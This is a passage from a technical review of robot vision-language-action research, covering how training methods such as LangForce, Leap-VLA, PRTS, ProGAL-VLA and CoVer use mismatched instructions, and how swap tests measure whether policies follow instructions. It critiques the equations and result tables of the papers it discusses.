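which measures how much the action a and the instruction l say about each other once the view is known. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. But the training loss replaces a with h, and that changes the meaning of the term.

The queries in the image-only branch attend only to the image, so h is a function of v and adds no information about the instruction once v is known. The true values of p(l | v, h) and p(l | v) are therefore equal, and their log ratio is zero for every instruction. The trained network can still give them different values, but only because it estimates the same probability in two ways.

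Lian and colleagues argue that h contains information about the action because the image-only branch predicts actions from it. But that information is predicted from the image, so it cannot include anything about the recorded action that the image does not reveal. Using the queries from the full branch would not solve the problem, because they already contain information about the instruction, which the network could copy without using the action.

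The second part of R is constant during training, so raising R only means predicting the instruction better from the image, which a policy with the vision shortcut can already do. The equation also fits poorly with the paper's measurement on LIBERO-Goal, where LangForce was worse than the ordinary policy at predicting instructions from images. The released code may compute the term differently, so this objection is to the equation as printed.

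For recorded actions, p(a | v) depends on the dataset and not on the policy being trained, so maximising log π(a | v, l) − log p(a | v) is the same as maximising log π(a | v, l), which ordinary imitation already does. The ratio provides a new training signal only if the policy produces the actions itself or a separate model judges how well an action fits an instruction.

### What LangForce gained

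On SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of trials on average, compared with 55.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Lian and colleagues ran LangForce 480 times on each of four tasks, but took the baseline's results from earlier work. The baseline's success rates on the four tasks (87.5%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 54.2%) are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task. If so, LangForce's lead is about two and a half standard errors, which means it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

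The comparisons with reduced versions are more informative.

| Version | Average success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Latent action queries only | 57.5% |
| Two branches without the ratio term | 61.3% |
| Ratio term without the image-only action loss | 63.3% |
| LangForce | 66.5% |

The ratio term adds 5.2 points to the version with two branches. This gain is surprisingly large, because the term as printed only trains the model to predict instructions from images, and the version in the second row did the same but gained 1.7 points. In LangForce, however, the prediction can also pass through the queries, which supply the action network. The term might therefore help the queries represent the objects and likely tasks in a scene, without making actions depend more on the words. Raising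 the term's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers success to 61.6%, about the same as without the term.

RoboCasa allows a more direct check of whether LangForce works by making the policy use its instructions. If it does, it should help most on tasks where instructions matter. The next table divides the 24 tasks into five groups by where the object starts or ends up, and compares the benefit of language in ordinary training with the further benefit of LangForce.

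| RoboCasa tasks | No language | Ordinary policy | LangForce | Gain from language | Further gain from LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into a container, then close it | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% | −3.7 | +5.4 |
| From a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% | −5.6 | +8.0 |
| From a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% | +5.5 | +10.0 |
| From a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | +7.6 | +0.4 |
| From a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | +16.5 | 0.0 |

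LangForce gained almost nothing in the two groups where language had helped most. In two other groups, the policy without language had already done better than the ordinary one. Each figure comes from 200 to 300 trials, so differences of a few points are noise, but the results don't support attributing the whole average gain, from 47.8% to 52.6%, to better use of language. These tasks mostly have one plausible goal per scene, so part of the improvement may come from better control.

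Lian and colleagues ran two real-robot tests with a Franka arm. For the first, they recorded 100 demonstrations each with an eggplant, a pepper, a carrot and a cucumber in the same scene. LangForce put the requested vegetable in the basket in 97 of 120 trials, and the ordinary policy did so in 71. For the second, they trained on green, blue and yellow blocks, with several colours on the table at once, and tested single blocks and sequences of two or three. With one block to move, LangForce succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 21. With a red block, a colour that was not in the robot's training demonstrations, LangForce succeeded 9 times and the ordinary policy twice. π0.5 did about as well as LangForce on both block tasks, with 25 successes on the first and 7 on the red block.

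In these tasks, the robot must pick an object by its name or colour, which is more than most single-task scenes require. The destination was always the same box or basket, so no instruction depended on a relation or word order. The paper does not distinguish trials where the arm took the wrong object from trials where it fumbled the right one.

Two related methods, like LangForce, use no wrong instructions and learn what instructions mean only from correct pairs. Xu and colleagues' *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* trains a policy on images and actions alone, then freezes it and adds language. Their later *APT* trains the action network on half the data without language, then trains the whole model on all the data with language. LangForce is simpler because it trains the parts with and without language at the same time.

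### Teaching a policy to stand still

The hinge does not specify what the robot should do under a wrong instruction. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains the robot to do nothing when the instruction is impossible. It keeps the ordinary imitation loss and labels each mismatched example with zero motion. This gives the policy a definite action to imitate, so the loss does not push any probability down without limit.

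Each negative pairs a scene from LIBERO-Goal with an instruction from another LIBERO suite. A pair is kept only if the simulator's object list shows that at least one object named in the instruction is absent from the scene. This gives 240 episodes with 27 different instructions, without any new recording. These episodes made up 23% of the examples in a further 15,000 steps of training.

Before this training, the policy still handled objects when given essentially any impossible instruction, for instance by picking up an unrelated plate. Yang and colleagues measured the change by the share of video frames with visible motion. They also checked that the robot could still carry out ten ordinary tasks, in two trials each.

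| Training data | Moving frames, impossible pairs used in training | Moving frames, new impossible pairs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-labelled negatives | 41% | 41% | 20 of 20 |
| The same, plus LIBERO-Goal demonstrations | 66% | 70% | 20 of 20 |
| The same, plus written reasoning and a verdict | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

With negatives alone, the robot still moved in about four frames out of ten. Yang and colleagues suggest that flow matching has trouble producing exact stillness, since many movements carry out a task but only one action is zero. Adding correct demonstrations diluted the negatives and made the problem worse. The robot stopped completely only when the vision-language model also learned to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on whether the instruction fits it. The policy then stayed still even when the verdict was not used to block its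 actions.

The first version of the verdict failed because the negatives allowed a vision shortcut. All examples with a verdict of "mismatch" came from LIBERO-Goal scenes and all the others from elsewhere, so the model learned to recognise the scenes and blocked every instruction in LIBERO-Goal, including the possible ones. Adding correct instructions for the same scenes fixed this. The corrected verdict blocked 166 of 180 impossible attempts and none of the 20 possible ones. At full weight, the text loss interfered with the action network so much that the robot completed only 6 of 20 ordinary tasks, compared with all 20 at a weight of 0.05.

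### Presence and relations

This training can teach a policy to check whether the named objects are present, but not how they are arranged, because the selection rule removes every mismatch in which all the objects are present. The rule has to remove these pairs, since labelling them as idle would teach the robot to refuse valid requests. For example, if the recording shows the bowl going into a drawer, "put the bowl on the stove" is still possible but requires a different movement.

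Even when the policy appears to check whether objects are present, it may partly be recognising sentences. In the LIBERO-Goal scenes, the correct response is always to act on the suite's own instructions and to stop on borrowed ones, so a policy could tell them apart without looking for the objects. The written reasoning is some evidence against this, since it named the objects that were actually missing each time the verdict blocked an attempt. A stricter test would keep the same instruction and add the missing object to the scene.

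Some instructions are impossible because they assume a relation that doesn't hold, such as "pick up the bowl on the stove" when the only bowl is on the table. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests such cases separately from missing objects, and distinguishes relations that the instruction assumes from those the robot is supposed to bring about. Idle-labelled negatives would need the same distinction to cover relations. With the bowl on the table, the robot should refuse "pick up the bowl on the stove" but carry out "put the bowl on the stove", even though the two instructions share most of their words.

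Benchmarks differ on what counts as a reason to refuse. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) puts missing objects in their own category and reserves "false premise" for requests whose goal is already met, such as closing a closed drawer. It also covers physically impossible and self-contradictory requests. Training on LOReL's reversed videos or ReWiND's rewound ones teaches a model to notice changes of state, but it does not teach a policy that a state may require no action.

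*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows why such training is needed. In its tests, a policy told to pick up salad dressing closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle used to stand. With the bottle back in place, the policy carried out the same task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. An idle label addresses the first error, and could address the second if the training data included nonsense instructions.

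Teaching refusal can also make a system give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) replaces the target in navigation instructions with a plausible object that is absent from the room where the agent is told to look. It finds that simply adding a "not found" action can lead an agent to choose that action before searching properly. A robot arm that sees the whole table has less to search, but objects in closed drawers raise the same problem. If the negatives train the robot to stay still whenever a named object is out of sight, it may refuse to fetch a spoon from a drawer.

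### Wrong instructions left in the data

Every method so far labels its mismatched pairs as wrong. Robot datasets also contain accidental mismatches, where someone attached the wrong instruction to a recording and training treats the pair as correct. The pair may be identical to a deliberate negative, but the policy learns to carry out the wrong task when given that instruction.

Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, tested how much this matters by giving 30% of LIBERO's recordings another task's instruction. Their audit compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording of each task, separately for the two cameras and the robot's joint and gripper data. It then combines these comparisons, giving more weight to those that clearly favour one task, and flags a recording if the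 most likely task differs from its label. They removed the flagged recordings and trained a policy from scratch on the rest.

| Policy success after 30% of labels were changed | No filtering | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object scenes with a different object requested | 15.0% | 30.9% |

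The figures are averages over three training runs. The 95% intervals for LIBERO-Goal do not overlap, while those for LIBERO-Spatial overlap widely.

The vision shortcut explains this pattern. In LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs its instructions, a policy that copied the corrupted data exactly would do the wrong task about 30% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, wrong instructions don't affect a policy that ignores them, so filtering out the bad labels only removes useful demonstrations of movement.

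Ordinary success rates on LIBERO-Object therefore do not show the damage. When Holk and colleagues kept the scene but asked for a different object, the policy trained on unfiltered data grasped the usual object in 40.3% of trials and the requested one in 28.3%. When trained on the data after the audit, it grasped the usual object in 14.3% and the requested one in 41.4%. The policy relies more on the words when clean labels make them more reliable. These requests differ in the name of the object, so the test does not cover relations.

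In simulation, the researchers chose which labels to change using the same video features that the audit later used to find them, which made the errors easier to detect. On real-robot data they changed 30% of labels at random, and the audit still detected most of the errors. In one tabletop dataset, success averaged 73.8% without correction, 78.8% after removing the flagged recordings, and 90.0% after giving them the instruction that the audit proposed. For placing objects, the hardest stage, removal lowered success from 50% to 40%, while relabelling raised it to 65%. Each of the placing figures comes from 20 trials, but it makes sense that relabelling would work better than removal, since a recording with the wrong instruction is still a good example of how to move.

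Accidental mismatches would also weaken a hinge penalty. If 30% of the recordings in a ten-task scene have a wrong label, and training draws l′ at random from the other nine instructions, then l′ is the instruction the robot actually followed in about 3% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the penalty would push the policy away from the correct action for that instruction. Drawing l′ from the most similar tasks would make this more common, because annotators are most likely to confuse those tasks.

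## PRTS, ProGAL-VLA and CoVer, scoring the fit of action and instruction

A separate score for how well behaviour fits an instruction can rank several actions or objects for the same instruction. This makes it more flexible than LangForce's ratio, which does not use the recorded action, or a margin penalty, which discourages one action without indicating a better one. Three systems from 2026 learn such a score. PRTS uses it to shape a policy's features during pretraining, ProGAL-VLA uses it to pick out an object before the policy acts, and CoVer uses it to choose between actions while the robot is running.

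### Learning values by classification

Reinforcement learning often uses a value function Q(s, a), the total reward a robot can expect after taking action a in state s. The state here is the camera images and the robot's joint positions. Contrastive reinforcement learning, mentioned in the first section, learns this function by classification.

Each training example combines a recorded state and action with a goal g, which is a later state from the same recording. The chance of picking the state k steps ahead shrinks in proportion to γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. The negatives are states from anywhere in the data. A network learns with InfoNCE to pick the true future state, using a score f(s, a, g) that is the inner product of one vector for the state and action and another for the goal. The ideal score is

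f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + c(s, a),

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the robot in state g at a future step drawn in this way, and c is the arbitrary term. If the reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g, then Q equals p(g | s, a). A model that can tell which goal a state and action lead to has therefore also learned a value function, without any reward labels. If one push opens the drawer with probability 0.3 and another with 0.1, their scores for that goal differ by log 3 ≈ 1.1, as long as c is the same for both.

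### Instructions in place of goal images

*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal state with the instruction. An instruction applies to the whole recording, so *PRTS* can't draw it from a random future step. It instead weights each frame by γ^(T−t), where t is the frame's time and T is the length of the recording. With γ = 0.995, a frame 200 steps before the end has 0.37 times the weight of the last frame.

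Let φ be the vector for a state and action, and ψ(l) the vector for an instruction. The first loss picks the instruction for a frame:

−γ^(T−t) log [ exp(φ·ψ(l)) / ( exp(φ·ψ(l)) + Σ exp(φ·ψ(l′)) ) ].

The sum covers the instructions l′ of other tasks in the batch, which are the mismatched negatives. The second loss picks frames for an instruction:

−Σⱼ qⱼ log [ exp(φⱼ·ψ(l)) / Σₖ exp(φₖ·ψ(l)) ].

Here j runs over the frames of the instruction's own task and k over all frames in the batch. The target qⱼ is the weight of frame j divided by the total weight of that task's frames. If the task's only frames in the batch are the last frame of a recording and one from 200 steps earlier, their targets are 0.73 and 0.27. Frames from other tasks have a target of zero.

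Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal score of a frame under its own instruction is (T − t) log γ plus a constant. Since every demonstration succeeds, this score also equals log Q up to a constant, so the value of a demonstrated action depends only on how many steps remain.

The proof doesn't cover a frame paired with another task's instruction, where the target is zero even if the robot could still carry out that instruction. A gripper holding a cup can reach the bowl as easily as the plate, but if the dataset only shows the cup going onto the plate, "put the cup in the bowl" gets a low score. The score seems closer to an estimate of which instruction people gave for such behaviour, and of how near the task is to completion, than to the measure of physical feasibility that Zhang and colleagues describe.

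The network that predicts actions also computes both vectors. An attention mask hides the instruction from φ and the images from ψ, so the network can't match the two vectors by copying the instruction into both, as LACMA's network could. Each frame has about 2,000 negatives from a mixture of datasets recorded with many kinds of robot. The sampling doesn't favour negatives from the same scene, so the model can reject most of them by the robot, the room or the objects. Recordings with the same task label count as matches, which avoids the false negatives that repeated recordings could cause in GRIF.

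PRTS starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. In pretraining, it adds the two contrastive losses at full weight to the losses for predicting actions, answering questions about robot scenes and predicting subtasks. Zhang and colleagues then attach a new flow-matching action network and fine-tune with the imitation loss alone. The finished robot doesn't use the score to choose actions, so any benefit from the contrastive losses has to come from better features.

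### What the contrastive losses added to PRTS

To measure that benefit, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a second model without the contrastive losses. They fine-tuned both models on standard LIBERO, then tested them on LIBERO-PRO and on LIBERO-Plus, a variant with seven kinds of disturbance.

| Success rate | Without contrastive losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.8% | 98.4% |
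| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instruction | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus, different starting pose of the robot | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects in swapped positions | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different object requested | 20.1% | 31.5% |

The last row tests instruction following most directly, since the scene stays the same and the request changes. π0.5 reached only 0.8% there, and PRTS scored 31 points higher. But the model without contrastive losses already reached 20.1%, so the contrastive losses account for 11 of those 31 points.

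The gain is also uneven. For different requests, success rose from 34.4% to 62.2% in LIBERO-Spatial scenes and from 20.2% to 33.8% in LIBERO-Goal scenes, but fell from 10.0% to 8.8% in LIBERO-Object scenes. The drop is surprising, because object names are what random negatives should teach best. Fine-tuning by imitation may have brought back the vision shortcut, but that doesn't explain why LIBERO-Spatial, which also pairs each scene with one task, gained the most.

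The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong instructions, because removing both losses removes the training on progress too, which compares frames under the same correct instruction. The largest gain in the table is for a different starting pose, where the instruction doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues asked a real two-armed robot for a soy-sauce bottle, with the usual block also on the table. PRTS succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, π0.5 in 3 and π0 in 1. π0 mostly kept taking the block, while π0.5 often chose the bottle but dropped it, so part of the difference is grasping skill. They did not test PRTS without its contrastive losses on this robot.

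They also inspected the score itself on one recording of a robot packing shoes into a box. Under the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 as the robot closed the lid. When the instruction named soy sauce and a green paper cup instead of shoes, the score stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. Neither object was in the scene, so recognising the nouns would have been enough to tell the wrong instruction from the correct one.

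### ProGAL-VLA, choosing an object before acting

Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, contrast objects instead of whole tasks. A vision-language model first turns the instruction into a short subgoal such as "grasp_green_mug". An object detector and a depth estimator list the objects in view with their 3D positions. The system then compares the subgoal's vector q with a vector kᵢ for each object, and averages the object vectors with weights

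αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. (The full model uses separate keys and values, as attention layers usually do.) The policy receives this average, the camera image and the robot's joint positions, but not the instruction. Whatever it learns about the request has to pass through the choice of object.

The grounding loss trains that choice with InfoNCE, which pushes the subgoal's vector to be more similar to the right object's vector than to those of other objects.

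Another vision-language model divides each demonstration into subgoals, and the object nearest the gripper at the end of a subgoal becomes that subgoal's positive, so nobody labels the right object by hand. This works well for "grasp the green mug". For "put the mug on the plate", either the mug or the plate could be nearest, and the loss accepts only one positive. The loss can teach the model to associate "green" with a mug, but the model has to learn relations between two objects from some other source of training.

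Darabi and Trivedi don't specify where the other objects in the loss come from. The natural reading is that they are the other objects in the scene, which would make them hard negatives, but the accompanying proof assumes that they come from the whole dataset.

The supplement also gives a different rule for choosing the object, which filters the list by the attributes in the subgoal and takes the match with the highest detector confidence. Under that rule, the learned similarities wouldn't affect the choice, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

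### Language ignorance and similar objects

Darabi and Trivedi define language ignorance as

Λ = 1 − I(l; a | v) / log |L|,

where v includes the robot's joint positions and |L| is the number of possible instructions. It is 1 if the instruction has no influence on the action, and 0 if the action reveals exactly which instruction the robot received. Like LACMA's sensitivity score, it doesn't check correctness, so a robot that fetched the wrong object every time, but a different one for each request, would score well.

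ProGAL-VLA also introduces a benchmark of scenes with similar objects, for example two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. Half the instructions identify one object, such as "pick up the blue block". The other half are ambiguous, such as "pick up the block", and the robot should ask for clarification. ProGAL-VLA asks when the entropy of its weights αᵢ is high, which means they are spread over several objects. Two equally good matches give an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a single clear match gives almost zero.

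| | OpenVLA | ProGAL-VLA without the grounding loss | ProGAL-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that failed on the wrong object | 41.2% | 22.4% | 6.3% |
| Right object ranked first of 8 | 41% | 57% | 71% |
| Language ignorance, simple instructions | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Language ignorance, spatial instructions | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Language ignorance, relational instructions | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
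| Success on clear requests among similar objects | 74% | 82% | 89% |
| Clarification on ambiguous requests | 9% | 42% | 81% |

In the middle column, where only the contrastive loss is removed, the rate of wrong-object failures more than triples. This is more direct evidence that the contrastive loss helps than the PRTS comparison, which removed two kinds of training at once.

The language-ignorance figures are harder to trust. With ten equally likely instructions, a value of 0.08 would mean that each action carries on average 2.12 of the possible 2.30 nats of information about the instruction. When tasks begin with the same reach, actions during that reach can't carry that much. Darabi and Trivedi don't explain how they estimated the information, so the ranking of the three models is more informative than the values.

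Of the three systems' tests, the similar-object test comes closest to testing attributes. In the example scene, however, "blue" alone identifies the blue block and "apple" alone identifies the apple. If the scene also contained a blue mug, the robot would have to find the one object that is both blue and a block. Some of the benchmark's scenes may require this, since their objects vary in type, colour and size, but results for those scenes aren't reported separately.

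ProGAL-VLA averaged 85.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Its headline gain, from 30.3% to 71.5% when the robot's starting state changes, is measured against OpenVLA-OFT+. ProGAL-VLA builds on a different policy, OpenVLA, which scored 3.5%. That score isn't a fair baseline either, because ProGAL-VLA was trained on LIBERO-Plus and OpenVLA apparently wasn't. The paper describes its OpenVLA as fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus, but its scores for the seven disturbances are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues list for a policy fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO.

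### CoVer, checking actions as the robot runs

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, leave the policy unchanged and train a second model, CoVer, to check its actions. One part of CoVer combines the image and the instruction into a vector, and another does the same for the robot's recent and upcoming actions. As in GRIF, the loss is InfoNCE in both directions: CoVer has to pick the right action for an image and instruction, and the right image and instruction for an action. In the second direction, a negative changes the image and the instruction together. The chain rule shows what this rewards:

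I(v, l; a) = I(v; a) + I(l; a | v).

The first amount is how much the view reveals about the action, which can be large because the positions of the gripper and the objects rule out most movements. Only the second amount requires the instruction, and it is limited by the ceiling from the first section. The instruction matters only if the batch contains similar views with different instructions. CoVer's final batches contain 32,768 examples from BridgeData V2, which makes such pairs more likely, but the examples aren't chosen to include them.

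At the start of a task, GPT-4o rewords the user's instruction in eight ways, based on the scene. The policy then generates five short action sequences for each wording. CoVer scores all 40 sequences against the original instruction, picks the wording whose five sequences have the highest average score, and has the robot carry out the best of those five. CoVer repeats this selection throughout the task. The rewordings widen the range of actions to choose from. CoVer only compares actions for the same view and instruction, a comparison that its loss supports.

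Kwok and colleagues measured how often CoVer ranked the recorded action first in a pool of 64. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of synthetic rewordings per instruction from 8 to 64, the model size from 250 million to 1 billion parameters, and the batch size from 2,048 to 8,192. They attribute the gain between 250 and 500 million parameters mainly to a larger text encoder, since the image encoder stayed the same size. But those two models also start from different pretrained networks, CLIP and SigLIP 2, so size may not be the only cause.

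More candidates also help, with diminishing returns. The average distance between the chosen action and the recorded one was 0.166 with one candidate, 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with sixteen. CoVer is far from perfect at separating recorded actions from randomly drawn ones, with a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.780. If the two kinds were equally common, it accepted about 24% of the random actions.

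### Verification compared with further training

Kwok and colleagues compared CoVer with fine-tuning π0 on the same reworded instructions. They tested both on SimplerEnv, using instructions that another model had reworded to make them difficult.

| Success rate on SimplerEnv | Four familiar tasks | Three new scenes with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
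| π0 trained further on rewordings | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained further, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The abstract gives CoVer's advantage over further training as 22 points on familiar tasks and 13 in new scenes. Those figures compare the last row with the third, so the policy with CoVer had also received the further training. When each method is used alone, CoVer's advantage is 13 points on familiar tasks and 12 in new scenes. By the paper's estimate, training CoVer takes about a quarter as much computation as the further training. However, CoVer adds computation while the robot is running, since producing 32 candidates with π0 takes 748 milliseconds, compared with 344 for one.

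It is less clear how much of the gain comes from CoVer's scoring of actions against instructions. In one of the new scenes, the robot has to put a blue Red Bull can on a plate, with a red Coca-Cola can nearby. The test instruction calls it "the energy can". GPT-4o gets an image of the scene, and five of its eight rewordings describe the can as blue, which makes the instruction much easier for the policy to follow. Success rose from 6% to 51%. The randomly chosen rewording in the table said "energy drink" without a colour, and the policy succeeded in 1% of trials with it. Running each of the eight wordings separately would have shown how much GPT-4o contributed.

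CoVer's strongest result on a familiar task was in stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 17% to 51%. Kwok and colleagues did not test the reverse instruction, to put the yellow block on the green one. They also did not give CoVer a wrong instruction while the policy kept the right one, which would have tested directly whether CoVer's choices depend on the words. In a real-robot test, two tasks required picking a named object from among distractors. CoVer raised success on these tasks by 30 and 60 points over the policy with further training, which often failed to identify the requested object.

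### Two cups on one table

Suppose a recording shows a robot putting a red cup on a blue plate, with a blue cup and a red plate beside them. PRTS contrasts tasks, so its loss penalises confusing the colours only if the batch also contains an instruction about the other cup. Such an instruction would rarely appear among 2,000 negatives from many robots and rooms. Because CoVer contrasts actions, it would need a recording from nearly the same view in which the arm goes to the blue cup to penalise the same confusion.

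ProGAL-VLA contrasts objects, and the blue cup is already in view. If its negatives do come from the scene, every such recording supplies a hard negative for attributes such as colour, and the loss penalises choosing the wrong cup even if nobody recorded the other task. The method doesn't supply hard negatives for the plate, because the policy receives one averaged object vector with no separate place for a destination.

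RS-CL and other contrastive losses between images and robot states are instead meant to improve how well a model's features reflect the robot's own posture, and they use no wrong instructions.

Another way to get similar negatives is to record many tasks on the same table. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses Language Table, a dataset in which a robot pushes coloured blocks around. It trains a contrastive model to match each image and movement with a caption such as "move the green circle near to the green star". The other captions in a batch also describe blocks on a table, so the model has to distinguish colours, shapes and directions. A caption and its reverse can each be correct for some recording, so the wording alone doesn't show which caption is wrong, as it can with edited sentences.

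Wulff and colleagues use this score to improve a robot's descriptions of its own next step. The robot's language model writes several descriptions of the same scene, and training makes the highest-scoring one more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring description serves as a mismatched negative produced by the robot's own model. Wulff and colleagues report movements about as good as those from ordinary training on human captions, so the method's advantage so far is that it needs fewer captions.

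## What policies do when part of the instruction changes

The scores in the previous section rate how well an action fits an instruction. They don't directly measure whether a robot's behaviour changes to match a new instruction. A *swap test* measures this by changing one element of the instruction while keeping the scene fixed.

### Four likelihoods

Suppose a red block and a blue block lie on a table. Instruction l_A is "put the red block on the blue block" and l_B is "put the blue block on the red block". Let A and B be the action sequences that carry them out. Starting from the same view v, a policy gives each sequence a probability under each instruction. If it follows its instructions, each sequence is likelier under its own:

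p(A | v, l_A) > p(A | v, l_B) and p(B | v, l_B) > p(B | v, l_A).

The table gives invented numbers for four policies.

| Invented policy | A, told l_A | A, told l_B | B, told l_B | B, told l_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores word order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Confused by l_B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Leans the right way | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

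The first policy can't tell the two instructions apart, and a policy that ignored language altogether would look the same.

The second policy is very sensitive to wording. Under l_B, an unfamiliar instruction, sequences A and B both become a third as likely, even though the robot should now do B. Someone who scored only A might conclude that the policy had responded correctly to the change.

The third policy passes both comparisons, but when told to put the blue block on the red one, it still puts the red block on the blue one twice as often as it follows the instruction. The likelihoods show only the direction in which the wording shifts the policy, so one also has to watch what the robot does.

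### Forks in a route

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured these four likelihoods in *NAVBIND* for models that steer a robot through simulated buildings. They took pairs of routes that share a stretch and then fork. For each fork, they joined the instruction for the route so far with either continuation, such as turning left or going up the stairs. The model's history and position are the same both times. The test covers 3,252 such situations and up to four actions after each fork.

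Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse check. They changed the route the robot had already taken and the words describing it, but kept the continuation and the correct actions, so the model's actions should stay the same.

| Model | Reported navigation success | Actions changed when the required branch changed | Actions changed when the correct actions stayed the same | Passed both likelihood comparisons |
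|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 14.2% | not reported | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 67.6% | 48.6% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 69.3% | 74.8% | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 74.5% | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest navigation success, but it passes barely more often than the 25% expected from two coin tosses. FutureNav changes its actions most often when the branch changes, but StreamVLN passes more often. JanusVLN and FutureNav also change their actions about as often when they shouldn't as when they should. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the earlier camera images also differ, but it shows that a changed output is weak evidence that a policy is following the instruction.

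StreamVLN makes each required action about 2.3 times as likely under the matching instruction as under the mismatched one. The factor is 1.6 for FutureNav, 1.4 for JanusVLN and 1.01 for Uni-NaVid. StreamVLN responds most strongly when the choice is between left and right, and less when it is between turning and going straight. Its response also weakens as the description of the route so far gets longer.

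StreamVLN predicts the correct actions better with original instructions than with recombined ones, and the gap is about twice as large on routes from its training data as on new routes. Sun and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting to the original pairings.

They call passing the test "instruction-action binding", but passing doesn't require binding in the sense of attaching attributes to objects. The continuations usually contain different words, so a single word such as "left" or "stairs" may be enough to choose the branch.

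### Asking for a different object

Most swap tests on robot arms change the name of the object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene and destination the same but requested a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's VLA model GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models learn to predict future camera images as well as actions.

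| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot, six scenes | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot, six scenes | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These policies usually completed the old task too. FastWAM did so in 95.0% of trials and never completed the new one. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that, with the same swap on the same suite, the model completed the old task in nearly every trial.

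When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original task on LIBERO-Object fell from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7 and from 99.6% to 49.2% for LingBot-VA. An unrelated sentence thus disrupts GR00T N1.7 in almost half of its trials, while a valid request for another object redirects it in about one in a hundred. An experimenter who tested only unrelated sentences could mistake this sensitivity for understanding.

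Replacing only the object names with arbitrary nouns reduced success much less than replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. Even on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy without language fails, π0.5 succeeded in 81.5% of trials with the nouns replaced, compared with 98.0% with the original instruction and 11.7% with an unrelated sentence. The verbs and the form of the sentence apparently carried much of the information the policy used.

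When the instruction is swapped for another task's, some policies often complete neither the new task nor the usual one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test that replaced the instruction with one for another task in the same LIBERO scene. One policy completed the new task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%.

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the requested name from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to find out where the name gets lost. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and the researchers conclude that the policies encode the target but that it doesn't control the action. However, the classifiers used the states at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the target's name. Their high accuracy shows that the name is still present in the network, but it doesn't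 show that the network has located the object in the image.

Their comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning is more informative. They split its instruction features into 12 components and measured how much each varied with the requested object and with the scene. From the second layer on, fine-tuning shifted all 12 from varying with the object towards varying with the scene. One would expect this if fine-tuning on one task per scene teaches the vision shortcut, but the analysis doesn't show that the shift causes the errors.

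### Moving the object as well

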